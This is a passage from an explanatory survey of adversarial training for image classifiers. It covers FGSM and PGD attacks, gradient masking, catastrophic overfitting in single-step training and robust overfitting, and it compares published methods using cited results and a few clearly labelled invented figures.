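# Overfitting to adversarial examples, and whether defences trained without them avoid it

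## Adversarial training and three meanings of overfitting

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda correctly with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, it labelled the photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

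The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on correctly labelled adversarial examples, usually generated afresh at each step. It has outlasted most of its rivals, but the robustness it produces can fail to extend beyond the training images, the attack that generated the examples, or the kind of alteration that the attack makes. Some researchers therefore favour exposure-free defences, whose training uses no adversarial examples. They argue that a model cannot overfit to something absent from its training, which is trivially true for one meaning of "overfit".

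Most of the evidence comes from three labelled image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

### Threat models and budgets

Calling a model "robust" means little without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits can paint the whole image grey, and no classifier could then identify what it originally showed.

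For images, the limit on capability is normally a perturbation budget, written ε. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the set of permitted inputs around an original image x as

{ z : d(x, z) ≤ ε }

where d is some measure of distance and z must still be a valid image. Any z in that set which the model misclassifies, having classified x correctly, is an adversarial example. Two distances dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, so each pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may move by up to 8. A common ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

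Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Moving all of them by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives a change of ℓ2 length about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget can move a single number by 0.5, sixteen times as far as the ℓ∞ budget permits.

We also need to specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) withhold from this attacker only the random numbers that a randomised defence draws at test time. A black-box attacker knows less, perhaps only the scores that the model returns for each query.

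### Two attacks, step by step

Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model with parameters θ does worse on image x with true label y. Training changes θ to lower the loss while keeping the images fixed. Both of the attacks that recur throughout this literature instead change the image to raise the loss, with θ fixed.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

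x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. FGSM uses only the direction and moves every pixel value by the full ε. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, this maximises the loss if the loss is linear in the image, because the constraint limits each pixel value separately. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts the output by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, ε = 8/255 and an average magnitude of 0.1 (chosen for illustration), the shift is about 9.6, although each input contributes only about 0.003 on average.

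Neural networks are not linear, so FGSM is only an approximation for them, but it often still makes them misclassify inputs. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection, which moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, recomputes the gradient after every step, and stops after a fixed number of steps. For example, with a budget of 8, a pixel with value 100 may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103, the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient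 changes sign along the way, the pixel moves back down, which cannot happen in FGSM because it takes only one step.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Goodfellow and colleagues also made adversarial training practical by mixing FGSM examples into ordinary training. A larger version of their MNIST network, trained this way, got 17.9% of FGSM examples wrong. As a control, they also tested training without adversarial examples. The same kind of network, trained on images with random noise of the same size, still got 86.2% of FGSM examples wrong with one type of noise and 90.4% with another. Random noise mostly cancels out, so a network can tolerate a lot of it without learning about the direction of change that harms it most.

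Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its now standard form:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations and E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the model's loss on a given image. The outer minimum represents the trainer, who chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, treats the result as the inner maximum, and takes an ordinary training step on the altered images.

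If anyone could compute the inner maximum exactly, a low value would guarantee a small loss at every permitted point, but nobody can do this for networks of useful size. The loss surface has many peaks, and gradient ascent leads to a nearby one, which may not be the highest. Exact methods exist, but the problem is NP-complete. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) could apply one only to an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and many runs still timed out.

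PGD only approximates the worst perturbation. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. The exact results of Carlini and colleagues support this on average, since a strong iterative attack came within about 12% of the true smallest perturbation. But in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than anything the attack found. So training against PGD teaches a model to resist the perturbations that PGD finds, which are usually close to the worst ones.

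With a weaker inner attack the approximation can fail completely. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples at large budgets, the network overfitted to what they call a "very restricted set of adversarial examples" and had no robustness to PGD. (Catastrophic overfitting is the name for the case where such robustness is present and then suddenly collapses during training.)

Training on PGD worked better. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the same seven-step attack, and 45.8% under a twenty-step version.

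### What a robustness figure measures

Those last three numbers describe one network and one budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A better attack can only lower the worst-case figure, so published figures are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, and often loose ones.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to tighten estimates of robust accuracy. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and maximise different losses. FAB, also gradient-based, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead tries random square-shaped changes, keeping those that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For randomised defences, a "rand" version averages the gradient over 20 evaluations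 at the same point and leaves FAB out.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models from published papers, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The publicly released CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues dropped by only three percentage points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

Much of the worst overstatement of robustness comes from gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines this as when the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples, so an attacker who follows the gradient misses them. For example, when a network assigns its chosen class a probability very near 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Dividing all the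 network's raw scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of the network's decisions.

One CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's collection had a clean accuracy of 79.28% and a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. The FAB attack, which needs gradients, left accuracy at 79.28%. Square Attack, which does not use them, cut it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together cut it to 18.50%.

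Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) says the problem with such defences is that they "target weaknesses in some attacks, rather than eliminating adversarial examples". This is a kind of overfitting to an attack, and it can happen without adversarial examples in training.

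To get past masking, an evaluator usually needs an adaptive attack, which *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes as an attack designed to fool one specific defence. The designer first studies how that defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that such attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack is automatic, so it cannot replace them, and its developers, Croce and Hein, recommend it as a minimum test.

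### The claim and its holders

The claim is that a defence trained without adversarial examples cannot overfit to them, and will therefore hold up better against unseen attacks, meaning attacks not used to train or tune it. The complaint that adversarial training overfits and the praise for defences trained without adversarial examples come mostly from different papers, and several of the researchers who make the complaint go on to use adversarial examples themselves.

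Song, He and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, warn of a "risk of overfitting to adversarial examples" that come from one specific attack. Their reason is that FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, so its examples all lie on the boundary of the permitted region and none represent the interior. They still train with FGSM but add loss terms that bring the network's outputs for clean and adversarial images closer together.

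*Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* says more strongly that concentrating on seen types would make a defence "overfit the given types of adversarial noise". The paper's results support this unevenly. On MNIST, untargeted PGD fooled a PGD-trained network on 9.63% of images, while an unseen attack that shifts pixels fooled it on 42.41%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 51.02% for PGD and 40.32% for the unseen attack. The proposed defence, a network that removes adversarial noise, is itself trained on examples from two attacks.

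Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeat the complaint about text classifiers in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, writing that the robustness from adversarial training is "mostly confined to attacks seen during training". Their detector still uses adversarial training, combined with other methods.

A related but separate objection often accompanies this one. Lindqvist faults adversarial training because it "needs to know the attack in advance" in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021), and repeats the point in *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022). This objection concerns what the defender must know before starting, so it would hold even if adversarial training generalised perfectly from one attack to the next.

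The positive half of the claim appears most plainly in *OTAD* (Gai, Wang and Zhang, 2024), which says that purification, or cleaning an input with a generative model before classifying it, can handle unseen attacks because the generative model is "trained independently from adversarial attacks". Gai, Wang and Zhang then concede that an attacker can use gradients through the generative model to make noise that it will not remove. By their own account, then, training the purifier without attacks does not guarantee that it will withstand an attacker who knows about it.

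### Three gaps

These papers use "overfitting" and "unseen" to mean several things. Three differences in robust accuracy distinguish these meanings. R(images, attack, kind) is the accuracy on a set of images under an attack, where "kind" specifies both the type of perturbation and its budget.

**Sample gap** = R(training images, training attack, trained kind) − R(test images, training attack, trained kind)

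**Attack gap** = R(test images, training attack, trained kind) − R(test images, strongest attack, trained kind)

**Threat gap** = R(test images, strongest attack, trained kind) − R(test images, strongest attack, another kind)

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe an imaginary CIFAR-10 model trained on ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Images | Attack | Kind of perturbation | Robust accuracy (invented) | Drop from the row above |
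|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ten-step PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 80% | |
| Test | Ten-step PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 52% | 28 points (sample gap) |
| Test | Strongest available | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47% | 5 points (attack gap) |
| Test | Strongest available | ℓ2, 0.5 | 25% | 22 points (threat gap) |

Each row changes one thing, and the gaps between rows add up to the full 55-point fall. Someone who reported only the first and last rows could call all 55 points overfitting, and readers would not know what to fix.

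The sample gap is overfitting in the ordinary statistical sense, applied to adversarial examples. Researchers use the term "robust overfitting" when, as training continues, robustness keeps rising on the training set but falls on the test set. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes this to fitting especially hard examples.

Song and colleagues are referring to the attack gap. For the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, moving from seven steps to twenty gives an attack gap of at least 4.2 points. This is a lower bound because nobody knows the strongest attack. Carlini and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the smallest adversarial change exactly, without relying on an attack. In the 35 cases that their solver completed for both a normal and a PGD-trained network, the average smallest change was 0.039 for the normal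 network and 0.165 for the PGD-trained one, a factor of 4.2. The iterative attack overshot the true minimum by about 12% on the normal network and 11% on the PGD-trained one, so adversarial training had not made that tiny network look any more robust than it was. The experiment does not show whether the same holds for large networks.

The threat gap needs more care than the other two because it compares budgets that may not be equally hard to defend against. In Croce and Hein's tests, one research group's CIFAR-10 model trained for ℓ∞ at 8/255 kept 49.25% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks at that budget, while the same group's model trained for ℓ2 at 0.5 kept 69.24% against ℓ2 attacks at its budget. To interpret a threat gap fairly, we need a reference model trained for the kind of attack that the original model was not trained for. "Unseen attack" in the attack-invariant features paper covers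 both this gap and the attack gap. Chai and colleagues mostly mean the threat gap, since a detector trained on misspellings may still fail on rephrased sentences.

An exposure-free defence has no attack gap by definition, because the first term in the formula is accuracy against the training attack, and it has no training attack. This means less than it seems to, because developers still choose an attack to evaluate the defence, and often tune against that attack too. If their reported accuracy is used as the first term, the gap reappears. Croce and Hein tested two versions of a randomised CIFAR-10 defence. Accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3% for the version with adversarial training, a loss of 26.5 points, and from 40.8% to 18.2% for the version without it, a loss of 22.6 points. The exposure-free version therefore lost slightly less accuracy but was still the less robust of the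 two.

A model that never trained on adversarial examples cannot have memorised them, but it can still have a sample gap because it can have memorised its clean training images. An evaluator can check for this gap by attacking those images and comparing the result with that of attacking the test set.

A defence trained without adversarial examples can still have a threat gap, because its designer can build in an assumption about the attacker. Chai and colleagues, who make the complaint about adversarial training, say that methods which add a penalty to the training loss are also "typically attack-specific". One such penalty pushes synonyms towards similar internal representations. It helps when an attacker swaps one word for another, but fails when the attacker misspells a word or rewrites the sentence.

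## Single-step adversarial training and the sudden loss of robustness

The attack gap is widest when the training attack takes only one step. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on FGSM examples loses its robustness to PGD, often within a single pass through the training data (an epoch), while still classifying most FGSM-altered images correctly. Researchers accept the risk because FGSM needs only one gradient computation to build each batch of examples, while ten-step PGD needs ten.

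### From label leaking to gradient alignment

The earliest sign of trouble was that a network scored higher on adversarial images than on clean ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on FGSM examples. It classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly, and 88.7% after FGSM had altered them with a budget of 8/255. They called this label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the pattern of pluses and minuses it adds to an image carries information about that label, and a one-step pattern is regular enough for a network to learn to recognise it. The effect vanished when they used an attack that does not need the true label and instead steps towards the class the network rates least likely. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017)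 reports label leaking even without true labels, and suggests that it occurs at budgets where a step along the gradient lowers the loss instead of raising it.

Preventing label leaking did not make the network robust. The network trained on the least-likely-class attack classified 74.5% of images correctly under that attack at a budget of 8/255, but only 3.0% under an attack that took many small steps. A network with no adversarial training classified 1.8% correctly under the many-step attack.

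Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined this network and found out why. One-step training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max problem with the loss at a single point, the one that the attack picks. A network can make that loss small by having a small loss everywhere within the budget, which is what the trainer wants. It can also satisfy

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y)

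which means that the attack picks a harmless point while harmful ones remain nearby. The same parameters determine how the network classifies an altered image and which alteration the attack produces, so training can lower the loss by spoiling the attack.

Several measurements suggest that adversarial training had weakened the one-step attack. On a standard Inception v3, the attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. The one-step attack fooled the trained network on 26.6% of images, but when Tramèr and colleagues used half the perturbation budget for a random step before computing the gradient, the rate rose to 64.8%. Altered images made with the trained network also fooled a separate, undefended network less often than images made with a standard one (31.1% against 39.2%), which indicates that the attack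 had become weaker in general.

Their remedy was to take some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, which the network in training could not influence. With three such networks, the one-step attack again reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss. The worst error rate under attacks transferred from unfamiliar networks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, although white-box iterative attacks still worked about as well as before. The network still trained on adversarial examples, but most of the masking disappeared once it could no longer shape all of them. This matters for the case for exposure-free defences, because the harm seems to come largely from a network's influence over its own training attack, and less from exposure to adversarial examples.

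In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting and found a much simpler remedy, starting FGSM from a random point inside the budget. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, plain FGSM training gave 0.00% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, and random starts raised this to 44.01%. Lengthening the FGSM step to 10/255 increased accuracy to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 returned it to 0.00%. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%, but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM training.

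It is still not settled why random starts help. Wong and colleagues suspected that plain FGSM examples were too uniform. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argued that variety is not crucial and that random starts work by making the perturbation shorter. FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which is more accurate over shorter distances. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM with a full step of 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. From a random start, the same step takes only about half the values to the edge of the permitted range, so the typical length falls to about 1.42. Their account would also explain the failure with a step of 16/255, which takes every value to the edge from any starting point and restores the full length.

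But the length of the perturbations cannot fully explain the loss of robustness. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports stable results on CIFAR-10 with N-FGSM, which produces longer perturbations than plain FGSM because it starts from noise wider than the budget and omits the final projection.

Random starts may also only delay the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a delay from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a network without random starts and used a few batches of PGD training after each collapse. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while ordinary single-step training with random starts collapsed permanently after around 15,000 batches. On this view, random starts help because they let training recover.

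Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proposed gradient alignment, which penalises the network when the loss gradient at an image differs in direction from the gradient at a random nearby point. If the directions match throughout the perturbation budget, the loss surface there is nearly flat or evenly sloped, so one step lands close to the worst point. The penalty requires extra gradient computations, which take up most of the time that FGSM saves.

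### How a network defeats a one-step attack

Take an image and move away from it in the direction that FGSM chooses. Let t be the distance moved, in units of 1/255, with a budget of 8. In a robust network the loss rises gently and steadily with t, so jumping straight to t = 8 finds the worst point on the line. Now suppose that training has bent the surface so that the loss is

L(t) = 0.2 + 0.3 · t · (8 − t)

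with numbers invented for the example. At t = 0 the loss is 0.2 and the slope is steeply upward, so FGSM jumps to t = 8. The loss there is 0.2 again, which corresponds to a probability of 82% for the correct class, and the attack fails. PGD with a step of 2 moves to t = 2, where the loss is 3.8 and still rising, and then to t = 4, where the loss is 5.0 and the slope is zero. It stays there, and the correct class now has a probability below 1%. FGSM training computes the loss only at t = 8, so the hump in the middle costs the network nothing.

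In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) traced how such a hump forms. Early in training the surface is close to linear, and FGSM and PGD do about equally well. A few batches before the collapse, the decision boundary starts to wrap around the original image and its FGSM version. The region between them is distorted, but the network still classifies it correctly. Then the distortion grows until the network misclassifies the region, and PGD finds it.

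They also took a collapsed network trained with a budget of 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of various sizes. Accuracy stayed high with a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply with a smaller step of 2/255, which they call "epsilon overfitting". Kurakin and colleagues had noticed something similar on ImageNet, where networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget, and they recommended drawing the budget at random for each image.

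Once the loss surface is distorted, training can distort it further. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) studied "abnormal" adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the images they were made from. Training on them worsens the distortion, which produces more of them. When Lin suppressed these examples during training, the sudden loss of robustness did not occur.

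### Weight drift

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the path of the network's weights rather than the loss surface around each image. Pan trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and ε = 8/255. In a single epoch, its accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) fell from 45% to 0.5%. It still resisted FGSM, so nothing in the training loop looked wrong.

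An epoch here is about 380 batches, which is too coarse to show what happened, so Pan repeated the training and saved both the current weights w and their exponential moving average w̄ every 100 batches. After each batch, w̄ moves 0.05% of the way to w, so it reflects roughly the last five epochs. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs.

Within 100 batches, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the direction of the training attack and that of PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two no longer had anything in common. The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% throughout. (These tests depend on recomputing the network's normalisation statistics first, because averaged weights with outdated statistics score no better than chance.)

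Pan then tested mixtures of the two sets of weights:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

The mixture is the average at α = 0 and the current network at α = 1. For 12 pairs of weights saved before and after the collapse, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, with the attack recomputed at every mixture. On the paths that ended in collapsed weights, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69–77% of its value and began to fall steeply at α between 0.6 and 0.8. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the robust ones.

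So the training loss does almost nothing to move the weights back. Pan argues that the random noise of training makes the weights wander along this flat direction, and that averaging cancels most of the wandering. The argument is informal, but the measurements of the path support the first claim well.

The cosine between the two attack directions gave a short warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness gave way. Testing with a weak multi-step attack gives no warning, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as PGD-10 was breaking the network. About 16% of the images that had been robust failed at least 100 batches before the median, and these were mostly images whose correct class had only a small lead over the runner-up from the start.

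The proposed fix is to check PGD-10 accuracy on validation images after each epoch and replace w with w̄ if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value. The threshold is 8 points because accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs and always dropped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of a collapse. With a threshold of 10 points, one run was reset an epoch too late and finished at 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.61% for the same run with a threshold of 8.

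Pan applied the reset to a stronger one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Without the reset, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and finished near 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With it, none of four collapsed, and the mean was 50.45%. Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. A control supports the idea that returning to the average is what helps, since a run that would otherwise have collapsed reached 49.99% with a reset at a fixed epoch and no monitoring. Pan calls the method attack-agnostic, but it uses the score against PGD-10, a multi-step attack, to time the reset, even though the network never trains on PGD examples.

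Plain FGSM training still reached only 38.34% with the reset. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which eventually shifts the average too. But Pan measured the flat path in plain FGSM training, and random wandering does not produce a persistent bias, so something else must be pushing the weights.

### Trigger patterns

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for the collapse. They compare it to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, or trigger, to some of the training images so that the network learns to predict a chosen class whenever the pattern appears, but behaves normally otherwise. They suggest that FGSM perturbations contain weak triggers of this kind, one for each class, and that a collapsed network recognises the trigger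 as well as the object in the picture. This explanation attributes the collapse to label leaking.

Their main experiments also use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but with random starts and a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice Pan's. The network's best PGD-10 accuracy was 26.01% before its robustness collapsed at epoch 13. At the end of training, its accuracy was 80.80% on clean images, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD-10.

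To test for triggers, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the FGSM perturbations for each class and added a loss term that discourages new perturbations from resembling it. This prevented the collapse, and the network finished with 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10. This is their best evidence, but it is indirect, because the extra term also changes the perturbations in other ways, such as making them more varied, and many unrelated penalties prevent the collapse too. Their measurements also showed that the perturbations for different classes formed clearly separate groups before the collapse and overlapped completely afterwards, which is not what one would expect if each class had acquired its own trigger. They explain this by saying that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation.

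They also borrowed remedies from research on backdoors. After a collapse, one epoch of fine-tuning on clean images let all three runs finish with their robustness intact, at 34.35% under PGD-10 in the reported result, although they warn that the collapse tends to return. They noticed that collapsed networks contain some weights far from the average for their layer, and penalising these outliers gave 36.21%. The same penalty helped with images deliberately altered to make a network learn the alterations instead of the content. With alterations of up to 4/255, it raised accuracy on clean images from 17.50% to 86.71%, but at 8/255 accuracy reached only 46.57%.

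### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Pan describes where the weights go and why training does not bring them back, while Zhao and colleagues describe what the network has learned once the weights are there. Pan's account does not include a steady push in that direction, but learned triggers could supply one. The accounts overlap, but they differ on whether the perturbation must contain something the network can recognise.

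Some existing evidence counts against the trigger explanation. The network that Tramèr and colleagues examined had trained on the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label, yet its loss surface was still sharply curved. Such curvature does not seem to require an attack that leaks the label directly, though the least likely class may itself be a clue to the true one. Pan also restored the fifth of the network's weight tensors that had changed most in the collapse, but this only raised robust accuracy from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. If the damage were confined to a small part of the network that detects triggers, a partial repair should have recovered more. But Pan selected whole tensors by how much they had changed, and did not look for the outlying weights that Zhao and colleagues suspect.

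According to Pan and Yao, LIET, one of the most robust fast methods, works by removing label information during training. Lin attributes the sudden loss of robustness to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" in the network, which is close to the idea of a separate pathway, and found that small adaptive changes to the weights during training disrupt these shortcuts.

A more direct test would be to transfer the triggers to other images. An experimenter could average the perturbations that FGSM produces for one class, add the result to images of other classes, and see whether a collapsed network now favours the first class. A network that has not collapsed would be the control, since its perturbations also differ between classes. If only bending matters, a perturbation computed for one image should not have this effect on others. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether anyone can extract the triggers and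 use them to cause a collapse on purpose.

Timing could also help show whether learning the triggers causes the collapse. If it does, the response to them should grow during the 200 to 300 batches in which the attack directions drift apart. If the response appears only afterwards, it is a consequence of the collapse. In the same runs, one could average the weight updates along Pan's flat direction. The average should be near zero if the drift is random, but show a steady push towards the collapsed weights if the model is learning the triggers. All this needs one set of runs at one budget, since the two experiments so far differ in both budget and training attack.

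Another possible explanation is the loss of features that help the network recognise more than one class. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost nearly all of them. Here too, the loss may follow the collapse rather than cause it, because those features may no longer be useful once the network has stopped training on effective attacks.

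### Fast methods against multi-step training

Pan and Yao compared more than twenty methods, using the same network for each dataset, 100 epochs of training and no extra data. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255 for some of them, and Pan's later result under the same protocol. CIFAR-100 has images like those in CIFAR-10 but divided into 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

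| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Hours (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 1.9 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 2.0 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 0.6 |
| FGSM with random starts | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 0.5 |
| Gradient alignment | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 1.6 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 0.8 |
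| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 0.7 |
| Reset to average (Pan) | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 1.1 |

The best one-step methods now match PGD training with averaged weights, using roughly a third to a half of the computation. Pan's method does slightly better on the two harder datasets, but its reset never triggered in those runs, so the gain comes from the underlying training method, with penalty strengths tuned for each dataset. PGD without averaging does much worse, so a fast method that beats only that version has not matched multi-step training.

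These figures make the collapse look milder than it is. The benchmark tests whichever checkpoint did best under PGD-10 on validation images, so a run that collapses can still be scored on weights from before the collapse. This is why plain FGSM scores 37.28% rather than zero. Choosing checkpoints this way sometimes fails to hide the collapse. ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs, which is about what one collapsed run among three would give.

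One-step methods also tend to lose more accuracy than PGD training when the attack is stronger. When AutoAttack replaces 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by 3.7 points for PGD training with averaged weights, 4.2 for Pan's method and 6.0 for LIET. For SSAT, another one-step method, it falls by 13.1 points, from 51.46% to 38.33%.

The fixes are less reliable at larger perturbation budgets. When Zhao and colleagues tested gradient alignment at 16/255, it collapsed in all three runs and finished with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their outlier penalty, combined with a more elaborate choice of starting point, finished with 22.21%.

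Changing the dataset can be just as damaging. Teymourian and colleagues tested fast methods on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, using the best settings from earlier work for each method. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM had 1.90% accuracy and AAER, a method that suppresses abnormal examples, had 1.89%, although both avoid collapse on CIFAR-10. Their own method, SORA, had 35.54%. It compares gradients that training already computes and shortens the attack step when the loss surface starts to curve. On CIFAR-10 it used the longest permitted step almost throughout, but on PathMNIST it had to keep adjusting the step. The differences were much smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where N-FGSM had 15.52% accuracy, AAER 17.18% and SORA 18.56%.

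## Long multi-step adversarial training and memorised examples

Training on PGD examples largely avoids catastrophic overfitting, but a network can still overfit to attacked versions of its own training images. The sample gap then widens as training goes on. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured the resulting loss of robustness and named this overfitting robust overfitting.

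### The curve after the learning rate drops

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255. They lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) on test images reached its lowest point, 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

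The same thing happened on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Norm | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
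| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

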